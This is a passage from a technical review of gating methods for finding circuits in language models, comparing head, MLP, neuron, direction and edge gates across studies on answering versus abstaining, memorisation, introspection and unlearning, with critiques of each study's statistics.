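Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including a 3-billion-parameter model both with and without instruction tuning. They used three types of task: mathematics problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and commonsense questions. They repeated every combination of model and task with ten random seeds. The method needs only prompts and target text, so it can handle worked solutions with many steps, for which matching corrupted prompts would be hard to write.

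On average, 63.0 per cent of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5 on syntax and 64.6 per cent on commonsense, compared with 39.0 per cent on mathematics. The share of facilitating heads was 25.6 per cent on syntax, 27.4 per cent on commonsense and 52.6 per cent on mathematics. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of mathematics. The length of the target text may also contribute, since a worked solution requires English, arithmetic and mathematical notation.

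These distributions look almost the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 99.2 per cent between pairs of models. This is weak evidence that the same heads have the same function in each model. The models have different numbers of heads, so the correlations presumably compare the shapes of the distributions, and two sorted lists of scores between 0 and 1 tend to correlate strongly whatever the heads do.

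Nam and colleagues tested the labels by ablation. They ranked the heads by each score and closed progressively more of the top-ranked ones, keeping the other gates at their $G^+$ values. They compared each result with the same heads fully open. Closing facilitating heads made the target text less likely, and closing irrelevant heads changed little. Closing interfering heads made the target text more likely until no interfering heads were left. This confirms that the gates do what the scores imply, but the test uses the same measure and almost the same gate settings as the fit. The test doesn't show what closing one of these heads would do in the intact model, where the interfering heads are open too.

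As a second check, Nam and colleagues compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, which tests a specific hypothesis about a head by swapping its output between two matched prompts. They repeated two earlier mediation studies on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first was a search for heads that carry information about the task a list of examples demonstrates, such as giving antonyms or capitals, and the second for heads that identify abstract patterns, such as repeating the first of two words after the second.

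The heads that mediation analysis identified had much higher facilitation scores than the rest ($t = 8.5$ for the first kind of task and 11.2 for the second). Each head's score in this comparison is its highest over 10 or 20 separate fits, which is reasonable if a model has several circuits for a task, because a head may appear in only some of them. Although heads with a known role tend to belong to some circuit that gating finds, gating also finds many heads with no known role.

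### Ten seeds, different circuits

Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads score 0.5 or more for facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but far fewer do so in every seed. The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of heads.

| Task | Facilitate in every seed | Facilitate in at least one | Interfere in every seed | Interfere in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
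| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

About a quarter of heads facilitate syntax in a typical fit. If every seed found the same heads, both facilitation columns would show about 26 per cent. If each seed picked its heads at random, about one head in a million would appear in all ten fits, and 95 per cent would appear in at least one. The real values lie between these extremes, so the model constrains which heads a fit selects, but only loosely. The selection is more stable for mathematics, where the share of heads found in every seed is at least a hundred times the 0.16 per cent expected from random selection.

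Some heads facilitate syntax in one seed and interfere with it in another. In Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1 per cent of heads facilitate syntax in at least one seed and 57.2 per cent interfere in at least one. Since these shares add up to 129.3 per cent, at least 29.3 per cent of heads must do both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 19 to 29 per cent in the other three models. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. They interpret the variation as evidence that a model contains several circuits that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task.

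A single fit can show that a set of heads is enough for a task, but not that any particular head in the set is necessary, even when its gate is at 1. It also can't establish that a head is irrelevant. If either of two heads can do a job, the push towards 0 closes one of them, and the closed head looks irrelevant because the other is still open. Heads that facilitate in all ten seeds are better candidates for a fixed role, but there are very few of them on syntax.

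### Separating instructions from examples

A gate fitted to one task can't separate the steps within it. To give the antonym of a word after ten example pairs, a model has to infer from the examples that the task is antonyms, and then produce one. Nam and colleagues separate these steps by comparing two formats of the same task. One format gives ten examples. The other gives a written instruction and a single example. They then fit one set of gates to keep one format working and disable the other:

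$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{format to keep}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{format to disable})$$

Both losses contain the same penalty on the gates, so the penalties cancel in the formula as printed, leaving only the difference between the two prediction losses. The second loss also has no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the total by making the disabled format worse, even if the format it is supposed to protect also gets somewhat worse.

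The gates were trained on five word tasks, including antonyms and capitals, and tested on a sixth, plurals, in the same 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. When the gates were trained to disable learning from examples, accuracy on plurals fell to zero with examples but in most cases stayed well above zero with a written instruction. Training gates to disable instruction following instead had a similar effect, with the formats reversed. Because the first set of gates also blocked learning from examples on a task they weren't trained on, the heads they close probably support inference from examples in general.

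The separation between instructions and examples is incomplete. On the plural task, closing heads to disable instruction prompts lowered accuracy from 98 per cent to 0 with instructions, but only to 92 with examples. Closing heads to disable example prompts lowered accuracy from 98 per cent to 0 with examples, but also from 98 to 21 with instructions. Nam and colleagues count instruction prompts as robust to disabling the other prompt type on three of the six tasks, and example prompts on four. On the remaining tasks, some of the closed heads probably also help to produce the answer.

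### Heads and MLP blocks that decide whether to answer

Language models often answer questions that have no answer, or whose answer isn't in the text they were given. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, adapted causal head gating to find the components behind a model's choice to answer or abstain. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), and gated MLP blocks as well as attention heads.

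They measure the choice between answering and refusing before the model writes anything. The margin $\Delta$ is the highest logit among ordinary first tokens minus the highest logit among 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal to answer, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A positive margin indicates that the model will probably answer. The margin's sign matched the model's full response in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average.

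The task loss raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. With $y = 1$ for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, it is the average of

$$-(2y - 1)\,\Delta(x)$$

Nguyen and colleagues use the same three fits but clip $\theta_i$ at −4 and 4, so a gate can't be pushed below 0.018 or above 0.982. They label a component commitment-promoting if its $G^-$ stays above 0.5, and abstention-promoting if its $G^+$ stays below 0.5. Because these labels can be unstable, they include a component in the circuit only if it gets the same label in at least 8 of 10 runs from different random starting points.

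The circuits contain 2.0 to 11.8 per cent of each model's components, with a median of 5.2 per cent. They are sparse partly because only 72 to 87 candidates per model had gates, and the rest of the components stayed active. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,056 components, this limited the circuit to at most 7.3 per cent. However, quadrupling the number of candidates in three of the models added at most three components to a circuit, and in the smallest of the three the wider search covered nearly all of the model. The seed rule also makes the circuits sparser. If two components are redundant and different seeds select different ones, each appears in about half of the fits and the rule counts both as irrelevant.

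The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are misleading, because a gate stays open if its component helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, whether the component favours answering or abstaining. For example, a component that adds nothing to the margin on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would be doing what an abstention signal should do. The loss would therefore keep its gate open, and the rule would label it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite case, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering both times, but their rule labels it abstention-promoting. In Nam and colleagues' terms, the commitment-promoting group facilitates the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the abstention-promoting group interferes with it.

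This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues find counterintuitive. When they removed all the commitment-promoting components, 31.7 per cent of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent switched the other way. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 60.0 and 0.0 per cent. If these components only promoted answering, removing them should have made the models abstain more. The group probably includes components that make the model abstain when it should.

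Amplification gives some support to the names of the two groups. Scaling up the commitment-promoting components by a factor of three lowered the rate of wrongful abstention from 32.0 to 21.0 per cent, and scaling up the other group lowered the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent. But a multiplier above 1 amplifies a component instead of removing it, so the ablation results are better evidence of a component's normal role.

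Nguyen and colleagues use the two groups to explain why models answer without support. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumber the others in the first 80 per cent of the layers, which suggests that a preference for answering builds up early and that later corrections are often too weak to reverse it. But if many of the components labelled commitment-promoting actually carry the signal to abstain, their position in earlier layers doesn't show that the preference for answering comes first.

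The evidence that the circuit matters for the distinction is better. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions using AUROC, the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, while removing random sets of the same size, drawn 20 times from outside the circuit, lowered it by 0.069. As in Keng and Sun's ablation, the random sets apparently contain too few MLP blocks for a fair comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, 11 of the circuit's 34 components are MLP blocks, while a random set of 34 from the rest of the model would contain about 0.7 on average.

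Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to abstain, based on what each circuit component adds to the margin. It was right in 81.4 per cent of cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin. The same classifier trained on random components from outside the circuit reached about 69.4 per cent, so the circuit's components carry information that most others don't. It is unclear how much of this is due to the gates, because the candidates were already the components whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. The natural comparison would be a classifier trained on the top of that list without gating.

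### Removing unneeded heads and verbatim memory

In the search on GPT-2 XL described earlier, the gates closed 729 of 1,200 heads and the model's predictions on Wikipedia text improved. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* examined how this affects memorisation. A sequence counts as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduces the following $k$ exactly. The same search also covered two Pythia models, whose training text is public. The table gives the results for $k = 32$, with averages over five random selections of heads as the control.

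| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 471 of 1,200 | 628 of 1,024 | 650 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, intact model | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, learned gates | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random removal | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Memorised, intact model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memorised, learned gates | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Memorised, random removal | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

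Removing heads at random also eliminates most of the memorised sequences. At $k = 50$ in Pythia-6.9B, 4,202 sequences remain after learned removal and 4,310 after random removal. The learned gates therefore help mainly by preserving the model's ability to predict ordinary text. For GPT-2 XL, the paper prints the same three random-removal counts for this experiment, which kept 471 heads, and for a second one that kept 642, so at least one set is probably an error.

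Exact reproduction is also a very sensitive measure. If the pruned model had an independent 92.6 per cent chance of choosing each memorised token correctly, the count in GPT-2 XL would fall by 91.5 per cent, since $0.926^{32} \approx 0.085$. A moderate loss of accuracy on each token can thus look like the near disappearance of memorisation, and other ways of prompting or sampling might still recover much of the text.

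The second experiment selected heads by their effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. It closed fewer heads than the first experiment, and different ones, and reduced memorisation less. In Pythia-6.9B, 780 heads remained, accuracy fell only from 78.1 to 77.6 per cent, and 7,222 of the 20,000 sequences were still memorised. Removing the same number of heads at random left 7,503 memorised but lowered accuracy to 41.0 per cent. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* concludes that memorisation is spread over many heads, because removing either of two different sets of heads reduces it.

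A loss of general ability could produce the same pattern. The paper reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to select its heads. A model pruned to predict Wikipedia well may have become worse at predicting web pages, code and other kinds of text, which many memorised sequences come from. Testing each pruned model on unmemorised text from its training data would show whether it had lost general ability.

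Some evidence suggests the effect is selective. In intact GPT-2 XL, the most likely token led the second by 7.68 logits on memorised sequences and by 2.02 on others. After pruning, the leads were 3.86 and 1.76. On memorised text, heads also less often placed nearly all their attention on a single token. But the comparison text was less predictable to begin with, and a general loss of confidence could reduce large leads more than small ones. The paper describes this evidence as correlational.

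### Two masks for the same report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used binary gates on attention heads to find out how a model reports a change to its own internal state. They ran the same prompt, a list of ten labelled words, twice. In one run they added a vector representing a concept to the hidden state at one of the words, and in the other they changed nothing. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none".

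Zou and colleagues use gates with the general formula $b + g(a - b)$, where $a$ is a head's output in the run with the added vector and $b$ is its output in the unchanged run. They apply the gates only at the last token of the prompt and search only the middle layers. One mask, for switching reports off, starts from the run with the vector and closes 32 gates. Another, for switching reports on, starts from the unchanged run and opens 32. Training uses the straight-through estimator and always selects exactly 32 heads. Zou and colleagues call the selected heads "gate heads", although they are ordinary attention heads to which the search attaches gates.

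Both masks changed the reports on new concepts and new words. The figures are percentages of trials.

| Model | "None" with vector added | Same, after the off mask | Position named in unchanged run | Same, after the on mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 81.5 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 60.7 | 37.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 80.7 | 12.2 | 62.6 |

On separate validation data, the learned masks had a clearly larger effect than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. The selected heads mainly control whether the model names a position, while one or two heads in a later layer have more influence over which position it names. Zou and colleagues combined the selected heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position with the later heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The model named the position from the later heads' run in 38 to 40 per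 cent of trials and the position from the selected heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent.

The two masks share 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. If the search could choose from $N$ heads, two random sets of 32 would share $32^2/N$ on average, so whether this overlap is large depends on $N$. If each random set also has as many heads in each layer as the real mask, this average changes only slightly.

| Model | Heads searched | Shared by both masks | Expected by chance | Expected with matched layers |
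|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 224 | 18 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 16 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 128 | 18 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The overlap is about two to three times what chance would produce, even when the layers are matched, so the two searches did not select heads arbitrarily. The shared heads are good candidates for a role in the report because the searches selected them both for producing it and for suppressing it.

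The 14 to 16 heads that appear in only one mask are harder to interpret, because even two perfect searches could return different heads from the same circuit. The on mask is meant to select heads whose outputs are enough to produce a report, while the off mask is meant to select heads whose removal prevents one. If either of two heads can trigger the report, opening one is enough to produce it, but preventing it requires closing both. If the report needs both heads, producing it requires opening both, but closing either one prevents it.

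The two masks were also trained under different conditions. For the on mask, Zou and colleagues fixed the later heads' attention on the right position and used only trials in which the model had located the vector correctly. For the off mask, they did not fix the later heads' attention, and they used trials regardless of which position the model reported. Both masks also had to contain exactly 32 heads, so some heads may have been included only to reach that number.

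For these reasons, the overlap doesn't measure stability, and it doesn't show that only half of the heads are reliable. Nam and colleagues repeat the same test with ten seeds, so disagreement between their runs does measure instability. A comparable test here would be to train the on mask several times from different starting points and count the heads selected every time.

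## What do gates on neurons, directions and edges add?

A gate on an attention head or MLP block treats the whole component as one unit, although an MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Gates on neurons or directions can show which part of a component a behaviour depends on, and gates on edges can show which later components use its output. But a component can be divided in more than one way, and the results of a search depend partly on the division chosen.

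### Two meanings of "neuron"

"MLP neuron" usually means a hidden unit, which is one of the activation function's outputs. Some researchers use the term for a coordinate of the vector that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 hidden units and 768 output coordinates. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, supports both definitions. It uses output coordinates by default because they take less compute to score and let it treat MLP blocks the same way as attention.

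The two kinds of gate divide the same output differently. If $a_i$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to coordinate $j$, the contributions $a_i w_{ij}$ form a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each coordinate. A hidden-unit gate scales a row, and a coordinate gate scales a column. Suppose a block has two of each:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
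|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden unit B | −3 | 2 |
| Block output | 0 | 3 |

Setting coordinate 1 to zero changes nothing, because the two hidden units' contributions to it cancel. Setting unit A to zero changes the output from (0, 3) to (−3, 2). A search over coordinates would discard coordinate 1, while a search over hidden units might find that both units matter. So counts of "neurons" from two studies are comparable only if "neuron" refers to the same kind of component in both.

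Hidden units are more natural parts of the block than output coordinates, because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. The architecture doesn't single out individual output coordinates in a comparable way, since later components take weighted sums of all of them.

### Gates on blocks, heads and neurons in one run

Haider and colleagues learn gates at six levels at the same time: attention blocks, MLP blocks, attention heads, the channels inside each head, MLP hidden units and MLP output coordinates. A channel is one coordinate of a head's output before the output projection, and a GPT-2 head has 64 of them. GPT-2 Small gets about 55,500 gates, only 168 of them on blocks and heads.

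The method runs the model on an original prompt and a corrupted one. In a task about years, the original might be "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", and the corrupted prompt replaces 1950 with 1901. The corrupted prompt runs through the model without gates. In the run on the original prompt, each gated component passes on a mixture of its output $a$ from that run and its output $b$ from the corrupted run, and the next layer computes on that mixture.

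A channel's contribution passes through three gates, one each for the channel, its head and its attention block. Because each of them mixes in values from the same corrupted run, the three gates multiply:

$$b + g_{\text{block}}\, g_{\text{head}}\, g_{\text{channel}}\,(a - b)$$

Closing any of the three removes the channel. After training, the method also closes every gate inside a closed head or block, so the final circuit is consistent.

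If the penalty were a plain count of open gates, closing a whole block would barely lower it, because GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP blocks but 36,864 hidden units. Haider and colleagues therefore scale the penalty within each level to lie between 0 and 1 before combining the levels. If the levels then have equal weight, closing one MLP block lowers the penalty as much as closing 3,072 hidden units. A single coefficient $\lambda$ weights the combined penalty, and the task loss has weight $1-\lambda$. Haider and colleagues chose values of $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 0.95 after a few trial runs. Performance collapsed above 0.975 in GPT-2 and above roughly 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B.

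The method closed 73.6 per cent of GPT-2's hidden units on the names task, but this figure includes all the units in six closed MLP blocks. The per-layer counts make it possible to separate these units from those closed inside blocks that stayed open. The last three rows of the table count only the parts of heads and blocks that stayed open.

| | Names | Pronouns | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 34 of 144 | 32 of 144 | 9 of 144 |
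| MLP blocks kept | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Channels removed inside kept heads | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Hidden units removed inside kept MLP blocks | 47% | 64% | 82% |
| Output coordinates removed inside kept MLP blocks | 20% | 45% | 67% |

These circuits still favoured the right answer on 96 to 99 per cent of test prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23 of 32 MLP blocks stayed open for names and 19 for pronouns, and in both cases the method closed slightly more than half of the output coordinates inside them. A search with gates only on heads and MLP blocks would have kept all of these removable parts.

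"Removable" has a narrow meaning here, because a closed gate supplies the value from the corrupted prompt instead of zero. If a hidden unit has the same activation for every year, then $a = b$, so its gate has no effect on the output and the penalty closes it. The model may still need that unit to complete the sentence with a year at all. The open gates therefore mark the parts whose output has to differ between the two prompts.

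The same caution applies to whole layers. In the years task, the method closed every gate in the third to sixth layers, which Haider and colleagues compare to skipping them. But those layers still contribute their outputs from the corrupted prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the task without them.

On the names task in Llama-3.2-1B, the method selected nearly the same heads from all five random starting points. Its selections were much more stable than those of causal head gating, perhaps because the gated model has to match the original model's predictions and the corrupted prompts differ only in the names. For MLP neurons, Haider and colleagues compare how many remain in each layer, so we don't know whether the same ones remain each time.

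### Gates on a shortlist of neurons

The unlearning method of Zhang and colleagues avoids gating every neuron by first selecting 1 per cent of the hidden units in each MLP block. Zephyr-7B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so the search learns 4,608 gates instead of 458,752. The score for hidden unit $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_t h_t\, w_t \left| a_{t,i}\, \frac{\partial \log p(y_t)}{\partial a_{t,i}} \right|$$

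The sum covers the generated tokens $y_t$ that the method flags as unsupported. The weight $h_t$ is larger if retrieved evidence doesn't support the token, or if the model gives the token a low average probability over eight runs with random dropout. The weight $w_t$ is larger when attention concentrates on a few tokens. The last factor is the absolute value of the gate derivative for zero ablation.

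Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of prompts needed to identify the right neurons grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The theorem assumes that these neurons have a higher average score than all the others. It therefore shows that a moderate number of prompts gives a reliable ranking by score, but not that the score finds the neurons responsible for the false claims.

First-order scores also miss redundant components. If either of two neurons can produce a false claim on its own, the scores may leave both off the shortlist, and training the other gates can't correct the omission.

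In a test of removing economics knowledge from Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 60.2 to 14.2 per cent on the targeted questions and from 58.6 to 57.2 per cent on the general knowledge test MMLU. It rose from 45.6 to 52.7 per cent on questions about knowledge the model was supposed to retain. The targeted questions come from MMLU and have four options, so a model without that knowledge should score about 25 per cent by guessing. The score of 14.2 per cent suggests that the model can still identify the right answer and avoids it, or that it often fails to give a valid answer.

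It is also unclear how far the gates close. Zhang and colleagues train them for one pass over the completions of 512 prompts, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0002. If the gates start open and each completion gives one update, a gate can move by only about 0.1. The neurons would then keep about 90 per cent of their normal strength, so the edit would weaken them slightly rather than ablate them. The distribution of the trained gate values would show whether this happens.

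### Gates on directions inside a head

The channels inside a head, like output coordinates, are somewhat arbitrary. The head computes its values with one matrix, $W_V$, and its part of the output projection multiplies them by another, $W_O$. Only the product $W_V W_O$ affects the rest of the model, so rotating the channels in $W_V$ and undoing the rotation in $W_O$ changes the channels but not the model's output. If a head's output on two channels is (1, 1), a rotation by 45 degrees can turn it into (1.41, 0). Passing on this output requires two open gates before the rotation and one after it. The share of removable channels that Haider and colleagues find inside heads therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent versions training happened to produce.

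Gates on singular directions avoid this problem. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple terms, gives

$$W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where the vectors $u_k$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors $v_k$. Leaving out bias terms, let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the head's inputs, weighted by its attention. With a gate on each term, the head adds this vector to the residual stream:

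$$\sum_k g_k\, \sigma_k\, (\bar{x} \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

Each term measures how much of the input lies along $u_k$ and adds a proportional amount of $v_k$. If all the gates have the same value, they act as an ordinary head gate. To use a corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces $\bar{x} \cdot u_k$ with its value from that prompt as the gate closes. A GPT-2 head has at most 64 such terms, so a mask on singular directions needs no more gates than a mask on channels.

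These gates can separate two functions of one head. For example, a head might copy names along one direction and punctuation along another. A gate on the whole head would keep or remove both. The $v_k$ are perpendicular, so closing one gate doesn't change what the head adds along the other directions.

But the directions come from the weights alone, so they may not match the functions a researcher cares about. If a task uses the direction halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, a search has to keep both gates open, which also keeps whatever else those two directions carry. When two values of $\sigma_k$ are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine their directions uniquely. A direction with a large $\sigma_k$ can also be unimportant to a task if the task's inputs have almost no component along $u_k$.

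### One output, several receivers

A gate on a component, even one as small as a neuron, scales its output for every later component. Suppose an attention head raises the score of the right answer by 2 through one later head and lowers it by 1.5 through a later MLP block. If the effects add up, closing its gate lowers the score by only 0.5, and the head looks unimportant. With a gate on each edge, the search can keep the helpful connection and close the harmful one.

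A component's derivative is the sum of the derivatives of its outgoing edges, just as a block's derivative is the sum of the derivatives of its heads, so the edge derivatives can cancel in the same way.

Edge gates can also distinguish between the ways one head uses an earlier component's output. A head computes its attention weights from its queries and keys, and copies information through its values. Bhaskar and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, treat these three inputs as separate nodes. If only the edge into the queries is necessary, the earlier component helps determine where the head attends, and if only the edge into the values is necessary, it supplies what the head copies.

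A list of important components also doesn't show how they are connected. If components A and B are both necessary, A may affect the output only through B, or each may contribute directly. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their gates can't distinguish these cases.

### Edge Pruning step by step

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, learns a gate for every edge in the model. One training step on GPT-2 works as follows:

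1. Run the corrupted prompt through the ordinary model and store every component's output $\tilde{y}_j$.
2. Run the original prompt and keep the outputs $y_j$ in a list, instead of adding them into one residual stream.
3. Build a separate input for each component $i$ by adding up $\tilde{y}_j + z_{ji}(y_j - \tilde{y}_j)$ over all earlier components $j$, where $z_{ji}$ is the product of the edge's own gate and the gate on component $j$.
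4. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions to the gated model's, and add a term that pushes the share of closed edges towards a target.
5. Update the gates by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

The gates on components speed up the search, because a single one can close all of a component's outgoing edges together.

The term that controls circuit size is

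$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current share of closed edges and $t$ is the target. Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the opposite direction to the gates, so the pressure grows for as long as the search falls short. The target starts at 0 and rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, which lets the search close the least useful edges first. Bhaskar and colleagues often set the final target above 1. No circuit can reach it, but runs tend to stop slightly short of their target, and an impossible one keeps the pressure high.

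At the end, the method rounds each hard concrete gate to 0 or 1. It chooses the threshold so that the share of open gates equals the average gate value, rather than using a fixed threshold of 0.5. The chosen thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

The table compares the method with two earlier ones on the names task in GPT-2 Small. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose loss does little damage. Every circuit leaves out 96.6 per cent of the edges and keeps about 1,100. The error is the KL divergence on prompts that the search didn't use.

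| Method | Error, 200 prompts | Time | Error, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| First-order scores | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the error of choosing at random between the two names at 0.69. Of the three methods, only Edge Pruning has a lower error. An Edge Pruning circuit that left out 98.8 per cent of the edges was as faithful to the full model, and as good at the task, as an ACDC circuit that left out 96.8 per cent. Edge Pruning's running time hardly depends on the number of prompts, because it always takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each.

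Edge Pruning's advantage depends on the task. The names task in the table uses 30 sentence templates. With a single template, or on the pronoun task, where the answer is "he" or "she", Edge Pruning was only slightly better than the other methods, and mainly for very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time or by first-order scores works well enough on tasks this simple. They also ran Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from programs, where it found exactly the right edges, and on a 13-billion-parameter model.

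Different runs find different circuits that are equally good. Across 12 random starting points, the size and error of the circuits barely changed. For each pair of circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of them, and usually got between 0.5 and 0.7. At those values, two circuits of equal size share 67 to 82 per cent of their edges. The shared edges are more likely to be necessary than the rest, which other edges can apparently replace.

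Another experiment points to replacement. Bhaskar and colleagues removed a circuit's edges one at a time, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Removing some other edges had a small effect in the circuit but none in the full model, possibly because the full model has backup paths that the circuit lacks.

### Component gates and edge gates compared

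A high share of closed edges is less impressive than it sounds, because closing a component closes all its edges. If a quarter of the components stay open, only about a sixteenth of the edges have both ends open. For example, the names circuit of Haider and colleagues keeps 40 of 156 heads and MLP blocks (26 per cent), which leaves only 6.3 per cent of the edges even if every remaining component connects to all the later ones. Edge Pruning kept 5.2 per cent in the same comparison, with a lower KL divergence from the full model (0.17 against 0.47).

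The two methods can also work in sequence. On another names circuit, Haider and colleagues learned component gates first and then edge gates. The component gates left 6.6 per cent of the edges, and the edge gates reduced that to 2.9 per cent, while accuracy fell from 98.4 to 96.1 per cent.

Their paper stresses that Edge Pruning removes no MLP blocks and no MLP neurons. Edge Pruning could not have removed neurons, because it has no gates inside an MLP block. The comparison counts a block as removed only if it has no edges left, so a block with one remaining edge counts as fully retained. These figures show that the methods produce different kinds of circuit, but they don't show that the edge circuit uses every neuron.

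### Gates on connections and weights together

Haider and colleagues also compare their method with DiscoGP, in which Yu and others learn masks on connections and individual weights at the same time. A weight mask is finer-grained than any output gate, and it can change the function a component computes, whereas an output gate removes the component's output.

Masking weights rarely removes whole neurons. A hidden unit in GPT-2 Small has 768 incoming weights, and it stays active unless all of them are zero. If a search removed 95 per cent of the weights independently at random, the chance that a given unit would lose all 768 would be $0.95^{768}$, or about $10^{-17}$. In Haider and colleagues' test on the names task, DiscoGP removed 59 per cent of the heads but no hidden units.

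The DiscoGP circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on 93 per cent of prompts, and by a wider margin than the other methods' circuits. But its KL divergence from the full model was 6.69, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning, so its overall predictions barely resemble the full model's. A search over weight masks has enough freedom to build a new solution from the model's parts. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros, while the other methods replace them with activations from corrupted prompts.

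### Learned gates and gradient scores on the same tasks

First-order scores did much worse than Edge Pruning, and Haider and colleagues found the same for small edge circuits. On the names task, a circuit that kept the 3 per cent of edges with the highest first-order scores never ranked the right name above the wrong one. But gradient-based edge scores came within 0.03 of a perfect 0 on the names task in GPT-2 in the interpretability benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. That benchmark averages over many circuit sizes and measures only the logit difference between two answers. KL divergence at one small size is a much harder test, because it covers every possible next token and a small circuit leaves little room for errors in ranking edges.

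Seth and colleagues compared several methods on the names task in GPT-2, with gates on whole heads and MLP blocks and the same number of components in every circuit. In the table, 1 means the circuit has the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted prompt. The table gives separate scores for replacing the rest of the model with values from corrupted prompts and with zeros. Known heads are the 15 that earlier researchers identified by hand.

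| Method | Corrupted values | Zeros | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scores | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| Integrated scores | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Learned mask (IBCircuit) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

Here the gradient scores did at least as well as the learned mask on nearly every measure, and took about as long to compute. However, IBCircuit learns its mask only from original prompts, so its training doesn't include the corrupted values used in the first column. It does about as well as integrated scores when zeros replace the other components, which suggests that part of its deficit comes from a mismatch between training and testing. ACDC is also at a disadvantage, because it selects edges and the test requires a fixed number of components. The results come from a single run on one task, and Seth and colleagues don't present them as a general ranking.

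The known heads are an imperfect standard. A fifth method in the same comparison, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts without using gradients, scored 0.89 with corrupted values and 1.00 with zeros. None of its 15 highest-ranked components was a known head, and 12 were MLP blocks. Either the earlier researchers' list leaves out components that matter, or several sets of components are each enough for the task.

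For single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues' learned gates clearly outperform integrated gradients only on the logit difference, the metric they were trained to maximise.

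## Which gates are affordable in a 7-billion-parameter model?

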